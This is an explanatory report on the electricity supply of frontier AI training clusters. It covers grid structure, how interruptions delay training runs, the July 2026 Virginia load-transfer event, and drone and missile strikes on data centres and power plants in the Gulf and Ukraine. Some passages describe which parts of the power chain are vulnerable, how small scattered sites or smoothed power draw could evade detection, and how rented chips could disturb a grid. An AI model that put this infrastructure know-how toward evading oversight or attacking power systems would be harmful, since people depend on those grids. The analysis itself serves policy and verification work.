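# Electricity supply as a vulnerability of frontier AI and a means of controlling it

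## How a training cluster gets its power, and when dependence becomes leverage

A frontier training run is the months-long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It runs on a training cluster, which is tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, at one site or several, all working on the same model. The chips need steady electricity day and night, in amounts that now rival those used by cities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, as having about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power capacity for its computers in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

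Most of this electricity depends on pipelines, power plants and power lines that belong to someone other than the cluster's owner. The supply is therefore a vulnerability for the owner and a possible means for others to control the cluster. An enemy might cut it, a regulator might ration it, and the parties to a treaty might monitor it for signs of an undeclared training run.

During training, a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. During inference, the finished model answers users. Both consist of enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on chips, each of which is called a FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, the run would take about 400 million years, while a cluster finishes it in roughly a hundred days.

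Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky, so 1 GW would supply more than 800,000 households. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a cluster that draws 150 MW for a hundred days uses 360 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 34,000 of these households use in a year.

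### From the fuel to the chip

A training cluster's power supply begins with fuel. A gas-fired plant burns gas as the pipeline delivers it and usually keeps little in reserve. A coal plant can store weeks of fuel on site, and a nuclear reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, so how soon a fuel interruption affects the chips depends on the type of plant. In the United States, pipeline companies own the pipes, and utilities or independent generating companies own the plants.

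Plants send their power out at high voltage because less of it is lost as heat. Utilities and transmission companies own the lines, and across much of the United States a separate grid operator, such as MISO in the Midwest, decides which plants run from one minute to the next. In China, state-owned grid companies own the lines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that the strongest American transmission corridors can carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, which is less than the 10 GW that the developer Crusoe says its Wyoming campus could reach.

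Transformers in a substation at the edge of the site step the voltage down. Either the utility or the data-centre company owns the substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses three features together to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: a substation, rows of backup generators and large outdoor cooling units. Even a site that opens on its own generators (on-site or behind-the-meter power) almost always joins the grid eventually.

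The best public account of power distribution beyond the substation is *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026), by engineers at Meta. It describes a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The site has five buildings of about 30 MW, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of sixty. Each main switchboard can carry around 3 MW and feeds smaller switchboards. These feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kW, which supply the racks that hold the chips. Meta treats each hall as a separate failure domain so that a fault in one does not spread to its neighbours, but a loss of the grid supply affects all sixty main switchboards at once.

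Such a site has little spare power. Ardestani and colleagues write that electricity has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on AI development, and they planned their cluster accordingly. They projected that it would do the most training if each chip ran at 80% of its maximum power, because the power saved would let them run more chips on the same fixed supply.

When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and last for minutes, long enough for generators, usually diesel, to start. Operators have often bought enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have far less backup capacity. At those sites, a long grid failure would stop much of the computing even if every generator started on time.

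The company training a model often does not own the chips it uses. Epoch AI's site-by-site records list Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, and Oracle as the owner of the one in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. The customer a utility can disconnect is therefore often not the company training the model, and the contract between the two companies is usually secret.

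### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, is the industry's standard for comparison. Analysts express other chips as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Published figures for the H100's power use range from 700 watts to more than 2,000, mainly because they include different equipment. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates 700 watts for the chip itself and about 575 more per chip for the processors, network cards and power supplies in its server. Storage machines and network switches bring the total for a 100,000-chip cluster to about 150 MW, before cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI accounts for those loads by multiplying the computers' power by 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere.

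| What the figure counts | Watts per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 | 70 MW |
| The whole server | about 1,275 | about 130 MW |
| Servers, storage and network | about 1,500 | about 150 MW |
| The whole site, with cooling | about 1,800–2,100 | about 180–210 MW |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a similar estimate of about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kW per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, uses a lower estimate of 10 MW for 10,000 chips, or 1 kW per chip.

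These figures are capacities, and a site rarely draws its full capacity. Training comes closer than most work, at more than 80% of the computers' maximum power by SemiAnalysis's estimate, compared with 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so converting megawatts back to FLOP depends on the chip.

### How large the clusters are and where they stand

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW and accounted for about 5% of the local utility's peak demand. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, gives both power figures.

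Three trends explain the growth in power between those two runs. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year. Runs have also grown longer, by about 26% a year, which spreads the computation over more days, and chips have become up to 40% more efficient annually. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and by 1.4 gives 2.27, so the power for the largest run has a little more than doubled each year.

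EPRI and Epoch AI expect the power used by the largest training runs to grow somewhat faster in the next few years, multiplying by 2.2 to 2.9 annually, because competition discourages developers from letting runs last much longer than the present hundred days or so. From about 100 MW in early 2025, that growth would take the largest single run to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI think the upper end is less likely, and they did not model whether anyone could deliver that much power.

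Construction since then has kept up with the forecast. New Carlisle stood at 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling, which EPRI's include. Counted EPRI's way, New Carlisle is about 1.2 GW, and a single training run that used the whole site would already fall within the range for 2028. However, Epoch AI warns that operators can split a site among many jobs, and that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

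It is less clear how large single sites will be after 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace the largest site would have between 3 and 4 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest on Epoch AI's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW. The list leaves out projects that have not broken ground, so it may understate future capacity. If it doesn't, either growth will slow or the largest training runs will have to span several sites.

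Most of the large clusters are in the United States, as are the five largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. In an older Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States held about 75% of the computing power in 2025 and China about 15%. The Gulf and Southeast Asia are catching up. Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100-equivalents at the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates by December 2026 and two million by the start of 2028, and nearly half a million at a site in Johor, Malaysia, by October 2026. Its site records cover only about 46% of the world's AI computing power and consist mostly of American sites, so a large Chinese cluster could be missing.

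Electricity may matter even more in China, judging by the best-documented site there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts for each. Colossus 2, which has about fourteen times the computing power, needs roughly 0.8 kilowatts for each. The Inner Mongolia site uses Huawei's own chips, and a developer who cannot buy the most efficient chips needs two or three times as much electricity for the same amount of training.

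### Dependence, vulnerability and leverage

Every cluster depends on electricity, an input that someone else can affect, but that dependence alone doesn't determine how much a cut would hurt. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. Sensitivity is how quickly and severely an outside change affects a country while existing arrangements stay in place. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has changed those arrangements as best it can. In their oil example, two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

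Vulnerability here means the harm that a loss of supply still does after the user has done what it can to replace it. Suppose two developers each lose 150 MW in the middle of a training run, and both clusters shut down. One developer restarts within days on idle chips at a second site, while the other waits months for a new supply, so only the second is very vulnerable.

The distinction also explains why a supplier has much more influence over a training run by withholding power than by raising its price. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 1 GW around the clock costs just under $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Doubling the electricity price would add a little over 2% of that capital cost each year, which a developer in a race would pay. Losing the electricity would leave the whole $38 billion data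 centre idle.

Leverage is the ability to change what a user does by controlling, or threatening, its supply. A user's vulnerability alone does not give a supplier leverage, because suppliers depend on their customers too. Epoch AI notes that utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts with AI companies, for fear that demand will fall or the customer will go bankrupt and leave them with lines that nobody needs. A utility that fears losing a customer has reason to be careful about threatening it. Keohane and Nye argued that power comes from unequal dependence, so the party that would lose less from a break has the advantage.

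Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, count 147 power plants in Southeast Asia that entities linked to China could influence, and they fear this influence could be used to coerce the data centres being built in the region. A stake in a power plant can give its owner some influence over supply, but it becomes leverage only if the data centres cannot buy power elsewhere and the owner can bear the loss of income and the anger of the host government.

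### Five conditions for leverage over a training run

Control of electricity gives someone leverage over a training run only if all of the following hold at once:

1. The run needs a large supply, concentrated at one site or a few.
2. Outsiders can see that supply, or the equipment that carries it.
3. The operator cannot replace it quickly.
4. Someone has the physical power to cut it, and either the legal right or the will to do so.
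5. Cutting it costs that party less than it gains.

The sections that follow test these conditions against wars, embargoes, grid emergencies, electricity law and proposals for international agreements.

Training sites tend to be easier to detect when their power demand is concentrated. A site of hundreds of megawatts needs high-voltage lines, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes are easy to spot from orbit, as they are at aluminium smelters that use similar amounts of power. But Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that splits 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to give a site away. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, so even a somewhat larger site would be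 one of hundreds. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a few giant campuses as long as they can get the power, because training is simpler at a single site. Developers with nothing to hide will therefore tend to build large, visible sites, while a government that means to break an agreement has a strong reason to use small, scattered ones.

Whether an operator can replace its power supply in time depends on how much warning it gets. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that a new grid connection of more than 200 MW takes over 55 months. Even the 122 days is longer than a hundred-day training run, so a sudden cut would ruin the schedule, but a year's notice would give the operator time to install turbines first. A developer with several large sites could also give up experiments to keep a run going, since final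 training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures.

Few parties can both cut a cluster's power and benefit from doing so. Utilities and host governments have the clearest legal right, but the utility earns money from the cluster and the government has usually tried to attract it. A rival state may gain a great deal from stopping a training run but has no lawful way to do it. Because most of the largest clusters are in the United States, American utilities, regulators and federal agencies hold most of the legal authority to cut their power. A foreign government that wanted to stop a run there would have to persuade the US government or attack American infrastructure.

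## What a power interruption does to a training run

How long a power cut delays a training run depends mainly on how long the cut lasts. A voltage dip of a few hundredths of a second usually causes no delay, because batteries cover it. A cut that outlasts the backup power delays the run by slightly more than the length of the cut, since the developer also has to restart the run. But if a momentary fault damages equipment, it can stop the site until the repairs are done.

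### Milliseconds

When lightning or a broken part short-circuits a transmission line, voltage falls across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line. On the evening of 10 July 2024, one 230-kilovolt line in Virginia short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each voltage dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to 25–40% of normal, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids.

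A data centre's backup batteries, part of its uninterruptible power supply (UPS), cover such dips too and return the computers to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. Some sites use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. At some data centres, the controls also count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, move the whole load to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid.

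The computers keep working during such a transfer. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, calls it a clean success from inside the building. For the grid, it is a sudden loss of demand. In July 2024 the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre load, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment. Some 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, when the counting controls acted, and did not reconnect for hours.

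### The Virginia event of 22 July 2026

Two years later, a much larger transfer took place in the same region. Matthew Wharton manages reliability engineering at PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. His *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) gives PJM's account and the preliminary findings of Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility.

At 07:56 that Wednesday, one of a pair of conductors on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion thinks the sleeve had overheated because of badly tightened bolts. The breakers worked correctly, clearing the resulting short circuit in two to three cycles of the grid's alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Utilities set such lines to re-energise automatically after a fault because many faults last only an instant. This fault persisted, so each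 attempt to re-energise the line caused another short circuit.

According to Dominion's log, the line had faulted four times in 21 seconds when data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power at 07:56:33. That timing fits the rule of three dips in a minute, although PJM has so far said only that the likely cause was the way the data centres respond to voltage. The loss of demand raised the voltage on the grid, and at 07:57:40 the high voltage caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect.

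Dominion's total load fell from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW, a net loss of 3,869 MW. The two waves total 200 MW more than that, presumably because some load had already come back. Demand across PJM's whole territory dropped from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, and PJM puts the transfer at about 3,800 MW. The split between the two waves is the least certain part of this account, because PJM's chart shows almost the entire fall by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's second wave.

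Power plants were now producing nearly 4,000 MW too much. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) to 60.092, and roughly 3,200 MW of extra power flowed out to neighbouring grids. PJM ordered generators to reduce their output and was back within its limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows thirty. To lower the voltage, Dominion's operators and automatic controls disconnected equipment that raises it and connected equipment that lowers it. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than most of the load had in 2024.

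The 2026 event was the largest of its kind that PJM has experienced. The events of 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, also in Dominion's territory, involved about 1,500 MW each. Neither PJM nor Dominion identifies any of the data centres in the three events as a training cluster. Dominion estimates that the two areas involved in 2026 handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, and none of the three largest AI sites is in Virginia. But a training campus concentrates in one place a load that in Virginia was spread over many buildings. New Carlisle, at about 1.2 GW with cooling, could by itself cause an event nearly as large as the one in 2024.

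After the July event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that large computing facilities "should not disconnect from the grid." PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require facilities of 50 MW or more to stay connected through such dips. NERC, which had already issued an alert, is preparing its own standards. Savalia favours such rules but concedes that riding through a dip lets the disturbance reach further into the building. The rules would therefore make the grid safer while shifting a little more of the risk to the operator of a training cluster.

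### Minutes and hours

Once the batteries are drained, a training run continues until the diesel is used up, provided the generators can power the whole site. If they can't, part of the cluster loses power, which usually stops the entire run.

If a power interruption stops even one chip, the others have to wait, because the chips work in lockstep. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the cycle. Each chip processes its own share of a small batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can start the next batch until that exchange is complete.

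Developers deal with interruptions every day, even when the power is steady. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Kokolis and colleagues, cited in *SPARe* (2026), found that failures become more frequent in direct proportion to the number of chips. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. *GoCkpt* (2025) mentions an earlier large run that restarted more than 105 times, in some cases after power outages, and never ran for longer than 2.8 days without stopping.

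Checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state saved on storage that keeps its contents without power, limit the work lost in an interruption. After a stop, the operator restarts the machines, reconnects the chips to one another, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. *PHOENIX* (2026) puts an ordinary restart of a small, 64-server job at 150 seconds, not counting the repeated work. Reconnecting 2,048 chips can take about 1,000 seconds, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Slow loading from storage adds to the delay. On the 504-chip cluster studied in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), restarts loaded data at only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum reading speed.

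Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely wastes work when something fails. *SPARe* gives a formula, from Saxena and colleagues, for the interval between checkpoints that keeps a cluster training for the largest share of the time:

T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r))

T_s is the time to save a checkpoint, T_f the average time between failures and T_r the time to restart. With a five-minute save, a failure every three hours and a one-hour restart, the best interval between checkpoints is 54 minutes, so a worked example can reasonably assume hourly checkpoints. A very large cluster fails more often, so it would do better to save more often, and would then lose less work at each failure.

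### The arithmetic of a 90-day run

Suppose a training run needs 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, and a restart takes an hour. Suppose also that every power cut stops the cluster but breaks nothing. A cut is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys half an hour of work on average. Including the restart, the run loses an average of 1.5 hours to each brief power cut.

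| Interruption | What happens to the cluster | Time added to a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| A dip of 50 milliseconds | Batteries carry it | None |
| One short cut | Stops and restarts | 1.5 hours (0.07%) |
| A short cut every week | Stops and restarts 13 times | 19.5 hours (0.9%) |
| 12 hours without power | Stands idle, then restarts | 13.5 hours (0.6%) |
| A week without power | Stands idle, then restarts | 7 days (8%) |
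| A month without power | Stands idle, then restarts | 30 days (33%) |

Someone who cut the power briefly every week would delay the model by less than a day, while a single month-long outage would lengthen the training run by a third.

The one-hour restart is the weakest of these assumptions. Llama 3's failures came so often that, at 1.5 hours each, they would have taken up about half the run, so restarts after ordinary faults must be much quicker. After a total loss of power, though, staff must bring back the cooling, network and storage before any chip can compute. They may not be able to do this as fast as they would like, because NERC warns that large loads need to return to the grid in a controlled way. If restarting took a day, weekly power cuts would take up about 15% of the run, enough to start to matter.

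### Weeks and months

Training can resume from its last checkpoint after a week or a year without power, so a long outage destroys no more of the training than a short one. It does delay the run for longer and leave equipment idle. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs $38 billion per gigawatt. If that is written off over five years, each idle month wastes about $630 million per gigawatt.

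A developer that cannot move the checkpoint to a second site falls behind, and how much that matters depends on its rivals. If the largest sites kept doubling in capacity every ten months, a competitor that kept pace could repeat the whole 90-day run in 45 days after a ten-month outage. At some point the developer without power would do better to abandon the half-trained model and start a larger one. To end a run rather than delay it, an outage probably has to last until that point, or at least seem likely to.

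All of this assumes that the machines are intact when the power comes back. If they have lasting damage, the operator must wait for repairs or new parts, and the length of the outage is no longer a good guide to the length of the delay. Such damage can happen without an attack, because training itself can wear out a cluster's power equipment.

### How training makes power draw swing

During training, chips draw close to their maximum power while calculating and little more than idle power while exchanging results. Because they work in lockstep, they all switch between the two levels at once, anywhere from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the job. Saving a checkpoint causes another steep drop, lasting tens of seconds, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Inference produces no comparable pattern. Choukse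 and colleagues put the training swings at tens of megawatts within one data centre and expect hundreds as clusters grow.

A grid can cope with a large steady load more easily than with one that pulses. Long transmission lines and groups of power plants have natural frequencies at which power swings between them, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make the swings grow. These frequencies are below about 1 hertz for long lines and between 1 and 2.5 hertz for neighbouring plants. Turbine shafts, which can twist until they fatigue or break, respond at 7 hertz or more. Choukse and colleagues measured a real training job and found most of its variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz. That makes power swings a more likely danger than shaft damage, although a different job would pulse at a different rate. Choukse and colleagues also cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty gas-fired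 unit in Florida set off oscillations of about 200 MW that stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a large training job's power draw could swing by more than 200 MW.

Swings in a cluster's power demand can damage its own equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data-centre industries. Several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines that power data centres. Batteries installed to absorb the swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. One unnamed person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had added batteries to protect them. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

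A person who works on financing data centres told Malik that some sites are running only about 80% of the time. If that is right and the lost time falls on training, 90 days of work would take 112 days. That would be a far greater loss than weekly power cuts cause in the worked example, even without an attack. The figure comes from one anonymous source and may describe only the worst sites, but investors have little reason to exaggerate it.

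### Smoothing the swings

Operators have three ways to flatten the load, and Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated each of them. The quickest to deploy is software that gives the chips extra work whenever their activity drops. The researchers' version, Firefly, runs unneeded matrix multiplications. It slowed the training job by less than 5%, but it wasted electricity and tied up ordinary processors, which had to check the chips' power every millisecond. A fault in the filler program could also crash the training job it shared a chip with.

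Nvidia's GB200 chips can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns electricity to stay above it even when idle. The chip also limits how fast its power rises and falls. In a simulation based on a real job's power record, setting the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For the 150 MW, hundred-day cluster described earlier, that comes to about 38 million kilowatt-hours, or under $4 million at ten cents each, a tiny fraction of what the chips cost. A bigger obstacle is that the floor cannot go above 90%, while brief peaks reach 110%, so a job that uses 100 MW can still swing by 20 MW, which a utility that allowed swings of only 10 MW would not accept.

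Batteries or capacitors in each rack avoid the waste. They charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while they calculate, which also lowers the peak demand on the grid. However, they cost more, take up space, and would have to be very large to cover the start or end of a whole run. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend a combination in which the chips handle the start and end, and the storage handles the rapid swings between. As a backup, they recommend a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and, if milder measures fail, disconnects part of the load, which might force an operator to stop its own run to protect the grid.

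Smoothing a training run's power draw also makes the run harder to recognise from outside, because it hides the pulse that distinguishes training from other computing.

Someone could also cause the swings on purpose. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) found that an ordinary cloud customer could disturb a local grid through the work it ran on rented AI chips, and that the disturbance could interrupt the data centre itself. The evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, and the most severe results assume a worst case on a small grid that relies mostly on sources such as solar panels.

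## Attacks on data centres and power grids in war

An attacker trying to stop a training cluster can strike the building that holds the chips or the equipment that supplies its electricity. Striking the building destroys the chips, the most expensive part of the cluster, and the owner would have to compete with rivals to replace them. An attack on the power supply leaves the chips intact, but lines, substations and power plants are too spread out for any army to guard them all. Such an attack can also black out nearby cities, which puts pressure on the government as well as the AI company.

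A grid can often route power around the damage, and a training run resumes from its last checkpoint when power returns. An attack on the power supply therefore causes a long delay only if it is repeated or breaks equipment that takes months to replace.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

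AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and networks so that a failure in one does not spread. AWS designed the UAE region, which has three zones, to survive the loss of one, but the strikes knocked out two. Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

The first strike started a fire. According to an AWS notice quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*, the fire department shut off power to both the building and its generators while it fought the fire. Backup generators cannot keep a site running when firefighters need all power off. The next day the site still had no power, and AWS could not say when it would be restored.

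AWS later listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. In one building the water was more than an inch deep and the damage knocked out more than a dozen racks of servers, according to a Business Insider report cited in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. In Bahrain, one zone went down with what AWS called a localised power issue.

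The outage lasted far longer than any grid fault described so far. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the data and computing resources held only in the first zone hit. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for reopening.

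AWS has not said how much of the delay came from the loss of electricity and how much from fire, water and broken walls. Physical damage probably caused most of the delay, because a building that had lost only its grid connection could have run on its generators. The case is therefore better evidence about strikes on buildings than about strikes on their power supply.

These were cloud sites, and nobody has identified a frontier training cluster among them. Most AWS customers restored their work in other regions, since each needed only a small share of AWS's computing capacity elsewhere. A developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 chips would need an idle cluster of similar size to do the same. Keeping a copy of each checkpoint in another country would still preserve the partly trained model.

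Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the American military there. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, though it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. An enemy that accepts the Guards' reasoning could target a data centre that runs inference for an army, even if no training takes place there.

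### Threats and strikes in the Gulf since March

In the spring the Revolutionary Guards named eighteen technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI firm G42. Then, in an April video, an Iranian military spokesman threatened regional power plants and technology companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the video showed a satellite image of Stargate UAE, the 1 GW campus that G42, OpenAI and other companies are building in Abu Dhabi. Iran was threatening an AI site to protect its own electricity supply.

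Reports of further hits on technology sites that spring give little detail. Debris from an interception fell on the front of an Oracle building in Dubai after the emirate's media office had dismissed Iran's claim of an attack as fake news. Bahrain reported fires at company premises on 1 and 5 April but did not name the companies or describe the premises.

In early April an Iranian drone attack damaged two Kuwaiti power and desalination plants and shut down two generating units, according to the Oman Observer (2026). On 17 May a drone started a fire at the edge of Barakah, the nuclear plant that can meet a quarter of the UAE's energy needs. The UAE's regulator said all units were operating normally, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said one reactor was relying on emergency diesel generators. Nobody claimed the attack and the UAE did not blame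 anyone for it, according to Gambrell and Magdy (2026) in *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant*.

In July the United States attacked power infrastructure in Iran. Kuwait then reported an Iranian strike that damaged several units at a power and water plant, and its electricity ministry asked the public to ration electricity, according to Naharnet's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks including on infrastructure* (2026). Two days later Kuwait reported a second attack, which damaged more units, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait reports second Iranian attack on power plant*. By early August Iran was warning its neighbours that it would "black out" the whole region if the United States struck its power plants, two officials told AFP, as reported in CNA's *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants* (2026).

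The attacks on power plants were part of a wider campaign. A Reuters investigation, republished by MarineLink as *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026), counted at least 135 attacks on 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf, some of them by Iran's allies. Several Gulf states ban the publication of certain images of the damage, and governments often attribute it to falling debris, so it is hard to tell from public sources how much generating capacity the region has lost or for how long. The war has also disrupted shipments of oil and gas.

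An April ceasefire and a June memorandum have not ended the fighting. Alashray (2026), in *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, reported new missile and drone attacks on 18 November. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that talks could resume if Washington was serious (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

### What sustained attacks did to Ukraine's grid

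The war in Ukraine provides much fuller evidence of how years of repeated attacks affect a power grid. Russia began large-scale strikes on the Ukrainian power system on 10 October 2022. Its forces had already seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which has a capacity of almost 6 GW and had stopped generating the month before.

The first winter's strikes mainly hit the network. On 23 November 2022 they cut off every working nuclear plant in government-held territory at once. Engineers reconnected the plants by the next day because the reactors were undamaged. Other repairs took longer. A United Nations Development Programme assessment in April 2023 found that the attacks had damaged or destroyed more than 40 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held areas. Crews patched the network well enough for Ukraine to resume electricity exports that month, six months after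 the campaign began.

In spring 2024 Russia turned to attacking power plants, and recovery became much slower. In April it destroyed the state-owned 1,800 MW Trypillia plant near Kyiv. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 GW of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand of 18 GW. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), available capacity that summer was more than 2 GW below peak demand of 12 GW.

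Centrenergo spent the next year and a half rebuilding. On 8 November 2025, after another mass attack, it announced that its plants were again generating no electricity. An attacker who can strike again before the repairs pay off gets more from each strike than one who attacks once, and the defender has to decide whether rebuilding is worth the money.

Ukraine kept its grid working largely by rationing power. Its remaining nuclear plants supplied more than half of its electricity, neighbouring countries sold it more, and grid operators cut off households and businesses in rotation, giving priority to hospitals and water pumps. The government also exempted companies from the scheduled cuts if they imported most of their electricity. Companies and cities bought diesel generators in large numbers and installed small gas-fired units, which gave the attacker more targets, each less important.

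Forecasts of power shortages in Ukraine have sometimes been too pessimistic. In September 2024 the IEA warned of a shortfall of up to 6 GW that winter, and UN human rights monitors cited estimates of four to eighteen hours a day without power. The weather was mild, and the cuts were less severe than the worst estimates. The winter of 2025–26 was harsher. After an attack in January 2026, Kyiv's mayor said that about 6,000 apartment buildings, half of those in the city, had lost their heating.

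No frontier training cluster was running in Ukraine, so we can only infer what would have happened to one. A site the size of New Carlisle would have drawn power equal to a tenth of Ukraine's peak demand in the summer of 2024. The government was cutting power to homes, so it would have had strong reason to cut off the cluster first, even if the cluster itself had not been attacked. In the United States, New Carlisle is much less exposed to a general shortage. Its demand is only about 1% of the load that PJM, its regional grid, was serving before the July 2026 disturbance, so an attacker would have to cause a very large shortage before rationing reached it. The site's connection to the grid is a weaker point than the overall supply.

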